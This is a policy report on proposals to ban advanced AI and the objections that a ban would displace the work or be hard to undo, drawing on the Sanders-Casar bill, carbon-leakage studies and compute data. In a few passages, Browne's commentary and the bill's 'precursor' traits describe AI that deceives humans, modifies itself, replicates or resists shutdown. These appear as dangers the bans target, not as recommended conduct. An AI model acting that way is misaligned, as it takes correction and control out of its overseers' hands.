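# Would a ban on advanced AI move the work out of sight, and could it be undone?

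## What bans on advanced AI have been proposed, and what are the two objections?

A ban on advanced artificial intelligence would be a law or treaty that stops companies, governments and researchers from building AI systems above some level of ability. No national legislature had passed one by early December 2026. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed bans that differ considerably in what they would stop. One would halt the training of the largest models, another would halt the construction of data centres, and several would prohibit building a kind of machine that, by most definitions, nobody has built yet.

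Opponents of a ban complain about its cost, the medicine it might delay and the advantage it might give China. Two of their objections are more fundamental, because they concern whether a ban could work and whether a mistaken one could be corrected. The displacement objection is that the forbidden work would continue in another place or form, where fewer people could watch it. The irreversibility objection is that a worldwide ban would be harder to undo than almost any other policy.

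People in this debate use its main terms loosely. Here, a ban, or prohibition, is a legal halt with no end date, which lasts until someone repeals it. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met. Relinquishment, an older and broader idea, means deliberately giving up the development of a technology with no plan to resume, whether or not a law requires it. Most recent proposals aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work, although the bills define it differently and the difference matters. Others aim at frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models covered change every few months. Several would regulate compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. People who want an enforceable rule often focus on compute because most of it comes from specialised chips,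 which inspectors can count.

### Joy's case for relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

The case for giving up dangerous technologies predates today's AI systems. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in 2000. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics mainly because their products might copy themselves. He rejected the alternatives to giving them up. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. A defensive shield, such as the nanotechnological "immune system" proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, might attack the living world it was meant to protect. Joy concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

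Joy's model was the renunciation of biological weapons. The United States had abandoned their development unilaterally and without preconditions, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons later wrote the renunciation into international law. Joy explained the American decision by arguing that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them ends up arming terrorists and rogue states against itself. Advocates of an AI ban reason in much the same way.

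Joy called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and argued that its difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden activity from legitimate activity. Nuclear weapons had been a fairly easy case because their military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and bomb tests leave radioactivity that instruments can detect. Legitimate and forbidden uses are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy therefore expected an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, with losses of privacy and commercial secrecy that people would resist. He also wanted scientists to be ready to blow the whistle, even at great personal sacrifice. His measure applies well to AI. Inspectors enforcing a limit on very large training runs could look for big facilities that use a lot of electricity, but to enforce a ban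 on a line of research they would have to tell one kind of thinking from another.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted nearly everything Joy had said about the dangers, some of which he had himself brought to Joy's attention, but he thought the remedy was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a general trend towards miniaturisation, and that many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons, so there was no central project to shut down. Any country or company that stopped would also be committing "economic suicide". He then made an argument that critics of AI bans have restated ever since: "Abandonment of broad areas of technology will only push these technologies underground". Development would continue there without ethics or regulation, and the least responsible people,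 such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise.

Kurzweil accepted relinquishment if it was "fine-grained". His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, under which nanotechnologists would give up building physical things that can replicate in a natural environment but continue their other work. A related design would make any self-replicating device get its instructions from a central secure server, so that a stray copy could not reproduce.

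However, he only asserted that a ban would drive work underground. His one detailed example was the computer virus, where defenders had held the damage to much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. That is some evidence that open defence can cope with a nuisance, but it doesn't show where researchers go when a government closes their field. His observation about the lack of a centre is more useful, since it implies that displacement should be severe when a field has many small projects, cheap tools and no choke point. Frontier AI in 2026 only partly fits that description, because the ideas circulate freely but a handful of companies train the leading models on very large clusters of chips.

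Joy and Kurzweil also disagreed, implicitly, about which mistake would be permanent. Joy thought it was invention, reasoning that ideas need no mining or refining and anyone can copy them, so "Once they are out, they are out". Kurzweil focused on the people a halt would fail, and asked who would tell the millions with cancer that research on their treatments was over.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

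The first AI proposal to draw worldwide attention was modest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not agree, governments did not impose one, and training continued throughout the six months.

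In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public consents. (A halt with such a condition is a moratorium in the sense used here, whatever its signatories call it.) Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed it alongside the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures. He gave his reasons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, arguing that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, replicate and resist being switched off. Browne wanted Britain to prohibit developing superintelligence on its own soil first and then assemble a coalition of states that would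 do the same.

The statement is only a few lines long and leaves out who would check compliance, and how. A month later, four researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP (the number of elementary arithmetic operations a training run performs), and would check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. People could keep using existing AI systems that the members consider safe.

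The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second ban is unusual because it could cover work that is otherwise harmless. A method for training a large model on chips scattered across many small sites, for instance, might be harmless in itself but still defeat a system that relies on finding big sites. A year ago, Scher and colleagues judged their scheme technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it then, but they warned that advances in capabilities or methods could weaken it and conceded that the political will was missing. Each improvement in training methods lets developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed cap becomes less strict unless someone keeps lowering it.

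The first bill in the United States was the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A draft dated 24 March would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts protections against the dangers of AI. Its sponsors were Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would cover upgrades as well as new construction, and only a later Act that expressly ended it could lift it. Besides safety, the bill addresses household electricity bills, the climate, jobs lost to AI and the use of union labour on building sites. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that a moratorium would ration access to digital services and damage American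 competitiveness. The bill would restrain AI only indirectly, because companies could still train whatever they liked in their existing data centres.

Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). They unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. A British bill with the same aim was circulating in the same weeks, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (TIME, 2026).

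| Proposal | What it would stop | Whom it would bind | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | All AI laboratories, by their own consent | None | Expired without a pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, if governments took it up | None | Public appeal with no legal force |
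| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | Training above a set scale; research towards superintelligence | Member states and those under their jurisdiction | Legal prohibitions | Draft without a state sponsor |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Data-centre builders and operators in the US | None reported | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), September 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, permanently; other advanced AI development, for a time | Any person or entity under US law | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Not law; long odds in Congress |
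| UK bill, September 2026 | Superintelligent AI | Those under UK law | None reported | Not law |

Both American bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### The two layers of S. 5493

The Sanders-Casar bill, the most detailed of the legislative proposals, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a moratorium. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if its capabilities match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

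The moratorium would stop development of advanced AI short of that line until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has issued safety rules. Companies would then submit plans to the department before developing a system and need its approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs.

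A list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill says "could lead to" superintelligence, sits between the two layers. Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a system with even one of these traits would break the law, even if a company only uses the system internally. The first trait, which the critic Del Schlangen quoted from the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is hacking into computers. Roll Call named three more: helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The remaining one is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which a September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave as an example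 of the dangerous abilities that would bring a system under the ban.

A person who violated the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Schlangen pointed out that criminal liability would extend to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The bill also covers possession, which widens its reach because some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. If one of those models has a listed trait, a person who has never trained a model could possess a prohibited system by having a copy on a hard drive.

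The permanent layer may well cover much of today's AI. The summary's threshold is AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is lower than superintelligence in the ordinary sense. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, AI roughly equal to human reasoning. Schlangen objected mainly to the traits. He quoted the sponsors' own statement that current models can hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and concluded that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories develop now. How much automation the first trait requires is debatable, but his reading is hard to dispute on hacking, since one trait is enough. The sponsors have a partial answer, because the new department would supervise the removal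 of dangerous capabilities, and a developer might keep a trimmed version of its model. But if Schlangen is right about the text, much of what the public would understand as a temporary pause would in practice have no end date.

The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies still endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on the risk, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill, asking for something "more measured".

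By November, Casar was considering a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. A day earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and had attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Asked how it would work, he referred to S. 5493. Schlangen noted that S. 5493 mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

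The skinny bill would be close to what Kurzweil meant by fine-grained relinquishment, except that it would ban self-improvement rather than self-replication. It would leave far more AI work legal, so fewer people would have a reason to evade it. But by Joy's measure, it could be harder to police than a cap on training runs. Engineers at every large AI company already use AI to write code and run experiments, and an inspector would have to decide at what point this becomes prohibited self-improvement.

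### The two objections as critics put them

Critics of the 2023 letter expanded on Kurzweil's warning by describing what could happen if some Western countries paused and others did not. They said researchers in the pausing countries could set up illegal laboratories and rent computing power remotely from countries without a pause. The researchers who care least about safety would be the first to work for foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment while their rivals were paused. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building nominally smaller models that use their size more efficiently. Enforcement would also become harder each year as training hardware became cheaper and more compact.

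The same reasoning applies to using AI as well as developing it, and a ban on use can move work out of sight without a foreign rival or a secret laboratory. A company that permits AI for a task can require the system to log its work as it goes, so that someone else can inspect the record later. If the company forbids AI, some employees will use it anyway on their own phones and others will go back to doing the task by hand. Either way, the employer may have a less detailed record than before.

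In Washington, the most common form of the objection is that the work would continue abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins at superintelligence wins outright, and that the United States intends to stay ahead of China. The sponsors of S. 5493 have tried to address this objection. Their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent anyone, anywhere, from developing superintelligence.

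That reply leads to the irreversibility objection. To stop AI development everywhere, governments would need institutions that could inspect and punish everywhere. Some critics think such institutions would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny, which they consider an existential catastrophe in itself. Critics also expect the decision to lift a pause to become a political dispute with little connection to the state of safety research. They argue that researchers confined to weaker models could not learn how stronger ones behave, so a halt would hold back the evidence that might justify ending it. Repealing a ban a generation later would also not give Kurzweil's cancer patients back the years they had lost.

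The two objections partly conflict. If a ban leaves many rivals working outside it, their progress would press the pausing countries to give up, so the ban should be comparatively easy to abandon. A ban that nobody can undo has to leave no such rivals. Critics can still hold both objections without contradiction by arguing that a global pause probably cannot be achieved, and that if it could, it would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. But they cannot claim that a single ban would suffer from both problems at full strength.

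Proponents of a ban dispute that it would move advanced AI work out of sight. They argue that the largest training runs depend on chips that inspectors can track, and that, as Browne put it for RUSI, no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. They also dispute that a ban would be irreversible, arguing that a legislature can repeal a law, but no one could undo the loss of control over a superintelligence or the deaths it caused.

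## When does displacement make a ban worse than no ban?

Almost any ban displaces some work. A ban on advanced AI could displace a fair amount and still leave the world safer, so a critic who predicts displacement has shown only that the ban would achieve less than intended. To show that it would do harm, the critic also has to say how much of the forbidden work would reappear elsewhere and how much more dangerous it would be there.

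### The routes out of a ban

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists ways a pause could backfire. It could send work underground or abroad, as earlier critics had warned. It might also exempt national security and so push AI from civilian into military hands, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Parties to a treaty might run covert programmes. In the extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern them. Bostrom did not estimate how likely any of this is. Other critics have raised a few more routes, which bring the total to seven.

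| Route | What continues | What could change the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Another country | Developers train models where the ban does not apply | Safety rules there may be weaker, or about the same |
| Covert project | A government or company hides development from the enforcing authority | Nobody outside can check it, but secrecy limits its size |
| Exempt programme | Military or other exempt bodies carry on lawfully | More destructive uses and less oversight, but perhaps tighter security |
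| Internal deployment | A company uses a model that it may not release | Outsiders cannot test it, but fewer people can misuse it |
| Research below the threshold | Small teams do work that the law does not cover | Many unsupervised sites, each with little compute |
| Shadow use | Employees or students use forbidden AI on their own devices | No log, though the task may be trivial |
| Manual work | People do the task by hand | No risk from AI, but often fewer records |

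Each proposal leaves different routes open. S. 5493 would, at least on paper, prohibit internal deployment of any system with a listed trait, whereas the data-centre moratorium would not restrict it. Shadow use and manual work result mainly from bans on using AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that severe limits on access, without a supervised alternative, would push people towards informal use and providers outside Western rules. It also points out that only a few countries have the chips, energy and skilled people to train a frontier model, so a displaced frontier project would have few places to go.

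### A break-even test

A simple model makes the objection testable. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose developers do A units of AI work, each with an expected harm of h. A ban covers a share r of the work. A fraction L of the covered work (the leakage rate) reappears because of the ban, and each displaced unit does k times as much harm as before.

Before the ban, the covered work does r·A·h of harm. Afterwards, the part that survives in a new place or form does r·A·h·L·k. The difference is

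change in total harm = r·A·h·(L·k − 1)

A ban is worse than no ban only if L·k is greater than 1. The other three quantities change the size of the effect, but not whether the ban helps or harms.

If a fifth of the work reappears and is three times as dangerous (L = 0.2, k = 3), then L·k is 0.6 and the covered harm falls by 40%. If half reappears and is three times as dangerous (L = 0.5, k = 3), L·k is 1.5 and the covered harm rises by 50%. For a ban that covers 60% of the field, total harm falls by 24% in the first case and rises by 30% in the second. If only a tenth of the work reappears, it has to be more than ten times as dangerous for the ban to do net harm.

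L will normally be below 1, since a ban seldom creates more work than it stops. It could do so if, as Bostrom worries, a push for a pause intensified competition between states. When L is below 1, a ban backfires only if the displaced work is more dangerous than the work it replaces. A critic who believes that foreign laboratories are as careful as American ones therefore cannot argue that a ban would backfire by sending work to them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with minimal oversight, but also calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. If that is right, k for work that moves to China may be close to 1, though secrecy or haste could still raise it.

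### Work that would have happened anyway

L counts only the work that a ban causes to appear elsewhere. Suppose a ban stops 100 units of work at home, and foreign laboratories grow from 60 units to 90 over the next two years. If they would have grown to 80 units without the ban, it displaced only 10, and L is 0.1. Counting all 30 units of foreign growth would put L at 0.3. With k at 5, that error would make a ban that halves the covered harm appear to raise it by half.

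Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes that factory owners move production for many reasons unrelated to climate policy, such as growing demand in another region. So a move that follows a new rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

Much of the argument about China concerns work that would happen with or without a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes a warning from AEI, an American think tank, that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Chinese laboratories could gain that advantage without doing more work than they had planned. This may be a good reason to oppose a unilateral ban, but the advantage is one of relative position, which L does not measure.

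A ban in the leading country could even slow work abroad. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a follower country that is six months behind the leader and progresses both by learning from the leader and by doing its own research. In his scenario, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. Gan derived the 81% from assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time rather than measuring it. But laboratories do copy one another, and the more they rely on copying, the more a halt in the leading country would slow work abroad.

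### Where the test goes wrong

The formula treats every unit of work as equally dangerous, but catastrophic risk is probably spread much less evenly. Suppose that five very large projects in a field of 100 carry 95% of the danger, and the other 95 share the rest. If a ban stops everything except 40 of the small projects, which go underground and each become three times as dangerous, 40% of the projects survive but the danger falls to about 6% of its original level. If the ban instead stops everything except one large project, which moves into a military programme and also becomes three times as dangerous, only 1% of the projects survive but the danger is still 57% of its original level. So if catastrophe requires concentrated compute, critics will overstate the problem if they count surviving laboratories, while officials who count closures may badly understate it.

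The test also leaves out timing. In Gan's scenario, the two countries take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He compared several ways the leader might hold back while the follower races on.

| What the leader does | Chance of global catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if both countries carry on to the end |
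|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

No work moves abroad in any of these cases, so L is zero at most. Yet the monthly ceiling raises the risk from 80% to 97% in the first column. It slows the leader late in the process, when models are most capable, so the unrestrained follower catches up and its contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. The sizes of these effects mean little, because Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single country developing at full speed, and the large benefit of the safety pause nearly vanishes if the follower continues after the leader finishes. Even so, restraint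 can backfire without displacing any work if it lets a less careful developer catch up at a bad moment.

L and k also change while a ban is in force. Gan assumed that compute would double every six months during a mutual pause. A follower who cheated at the start would then need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, while one who cheated two years later would need less than six. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that rules based on the scale of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, could fail if developers find other ways to improve their models. In the simple model, if L starts at 0.2 and grows by a quarter each year while k stays at 3, the ban starts to do net harm during its third year.

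Finally, the formula leaves out benefits. Suppose that each unit of work brings a benefit of b, whether or not it is displaced. A ban is then worth having only if the harm it prevents, h·(1 − L·k), is greater than the benefit it loses, b·(1 − L). Without leakage, h must exceed b. With L at 0.2 and k at 3, h must exceed 2b. Displacement can therefore make a ban worse than no ban well before L·k reaches 1.

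People disagree sharply about how large b might be. Bostrom calculated that launching superintelligence immediately would be better for people alive today than never launching it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. He assumed that success would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and he left out future generations. Someone who rejects either choice will get a much lower figure.

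### What economists have found about carbon leakage

Nobody has measured L or k for a ban on frontier AI, because no such ban has been in force. Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country makes its firms pay for carbon emissions, some production may move to countries that do not. Fowlie and Reguant (2018), in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, define leakage as the increase in foreign emissions that the domestic rule causes. They approximate it by multiplying the extra foreign output by its emissions per unit.

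Economists usually express the result as a percentage of the domestic cut, so a carbon leakage rate is closer to L·k than to L. A rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the lost production moved to equally dirty plants, or that a tenth moved to plants twice as dirty. At 100%, the policy leaves global emissions unchanged, and above that it raises them.

The most recent broad review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found modelled leakage rates from −8% to 90% across 25 studies, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions outside the scheme also fell, for instance because cleaner technology spread. Caron (2022), in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, put average economy-wide estimates at 10–30% and judged that too low to count as an argument against climate policy. An OECD working paper, *How different climate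 policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated rates from data on manufacturing in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3% and the average 14%, with much higher rates in basic metals and in small open economies. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, gave a rough estimate of 13% for cement and steel.

Models usually predict more leakage than researchers find afterwards, partly because the two methods measure different things. A modeller can hold everything except the policy constant, but the result depends on assumptions such as how readily buyers switch to foreign goods. A researcher with real data has to separate the policy's effects from those of recessions and energy prices, and can usually measure only one channel of leakage at a time. Real policies were also gentler than those in many models. In the early phases of the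 European Union's carbon market, governments gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so low leakage there is partly evidence that this protection worked.

The models also leave out some leakage, because many modellers assume that capital cannot move. When Chen and colleagues pooled the measured results, they found no significant effect on international trade but a clear one on investment. In China's pilot schemes, firms had begun shifting investment to other regions within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne.

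Some of these findings probably carry over to AI. Chen and colleagues found that the modelled leakage rate fell by nearly five percentage points for each additional ten percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covered. They cite a model by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% once China joined the European Union's effort. They also describe work suggesting that size thresholds push resources towards smaller, dirtier firms, and any AI law with a compute threshold may carry a similar risk. Leakage can also happen without anyone moving, because lower demand for fuel in one region reduces its world price and people elsewhere burn more. A ban on large training runs in the United States could likewise make chips cheaper for everyone else, unless export controls kept the chips in the country.

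Still, the reassuring averages come from policies milder than a ban. A firm facing a carbon price can pay it and stay, or clean up its plant, but a developer facing a ban has to stop, move or break the law. Transport costs also keep many factories near their customers, but a company can sell access to an AI model abroad at almost no cost.

*Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) reports the best-known result above 100%, with leakage of up to 130%. Babiker modelled energy-intensive industry as a few large firms that compete strategically and whose costs per unit fall as output grows. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, considered such outcomes unlikely in practice, partly because governments adjust their policies to prevent them. But frontier AI resembles Babiker's model in having a few large firms with enormous fixed costs, so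 an AI ban may be closer to his case than to the average one. The main difference is that a frontier developer who wants to relocate needs a very large supply of specialised chips, which governments can try to withhold.

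## Would AI development move to other countries?

The most common argument against a national ban is that other countries would continue the work. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made this argument in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He had told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. But he opposed S. 5493 on the day its sponsors announced it, calling a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He preferred to let companies build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. Companies could work towards that standard themselves, whereas they would need Congress to lift the ban.

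The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected on the same day (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, said that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". He expected a ban to harm American competitiveness and security "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had made a similar complaint about the data-centre bill in March. Reason (2026) quoted his suggestion that its sponsors rename it the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Thierer and two co-authors had also opposed the 2023 letter in R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, pointing out that the Soviet Union had ignored the treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme. Joy had used that treaty as his model for relinquishment. The Soviet programme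 is a fair warning about cheating, but it is weaker evidence that abstaining puts a country at a disadvantage, because the United States never restarted its own programme and it is hard to name anything the Soviet Union gained from having one. A lead in AI would presumably be worth much more than a lead in biological weapons, unless the most advanced systems turn out to be as dangerous to their owners as a plague.

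Marcus, Castro and Thierer worry mainly about China's relative position, not about AI development moving abroad. The Washington Times (2026) published a prediction that a federal moratorium on data centres would send American capital to the Nordic countries and India. Kimball, in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*, expected less movement. He thought companies would keep expanding AI both in the United States and abroad, though expansion at home would be slower and more expensive.

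### What can move, and how quickly

Researchers could move to another country within months, and some could work for a foreign laboratory from home. Model weights could move even faster. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A laboratory that relocated could therefore resume roughly where it left off, but it would need a lot of compute to make further progress.

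In 2023, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, partly because computing power was "readily accessible". That is still true of small projects, but compute at the frontier is now very concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, while five American companies owned 71%.

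The largest sites are American too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with chips and servers that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed with 946, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. These figures are approximate, since about one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. The five largest sites that companies plan to finish by 2028 are also in the United States.

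Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated that it has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% as much as Colossus 2 has, although Horinger can draw 18% as much electricity. Huawei's chips there deliver only about 40% as much computing per unit of electricity, so a Chinese site that relied on them would need about 2.5 times as much electricity to match an American one.

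Suppose the United States has 72 of every 100 units of AI compute and bans their use for frontier training. The rest of the world has 28 units and would have to add 36, more than doubling its compute, to replace half of what the ban stopped. ITIF's claim that an American ban would do nothing about the risk is therefore too strong, at least for the first year or two.

After that, the claim that development would move abroad could become more accurate. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) modelled what attracts their builders to a country and found that the time it takes to get power matters most, ahead of energy prices and tax incentives. If the United States stopped buying chips for frontier training but let Nvidia sell them anywhere, countries with spare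 electricity and quick permits could probably build substantial replacements in about two years.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The results are the best available evidence on whether a government can keep compute out of a country that wants it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers made one estimate from the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing from legitimate supply chains and another from the number of chips dealers in China were selling, and the two results overlapped. The documented cases came to only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assumed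 that the authorities and the press find between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Customs records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI noted that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

The median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of China's AI compute, so smuggling matters a great deal to Chinese developers. But that amount is only about 3% of the world's stock, and a little over half of what Colossus 2 now has at one site. Estimates of China's total also vary. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two analysts, one working from supply and the other from demand, separately arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply about two million.

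The share of blocked compute that smugglers replaced depends on how much China would have acquired without the controls, which nobody knows. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the world stock is roughly 22 million H100-equivalents, of which China obtained about 1.2 million legally or from its own factories. If China would otherwise have acquired a fifth of the world's compute, the controls blocked about 3.2 million and smugglers replaced about a fifth of that. If it would have acquired only a tenth, the controls blocked about one million and smugglers replaced two-thirds.

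These numbers leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) described such rentals as largely unregulated and legal under American law at the time. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 advanced chips in Indonesia, which Tan considered enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one.

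Many Chinese AI companies now train their models abroad and run them at home, where weaker chips are good enough for that work. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the growing legal risk of this arrangement, reported that contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor had risen from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. Cloud providers do not publish how much of their compute goes to Chinese customers, so the total is unknown.

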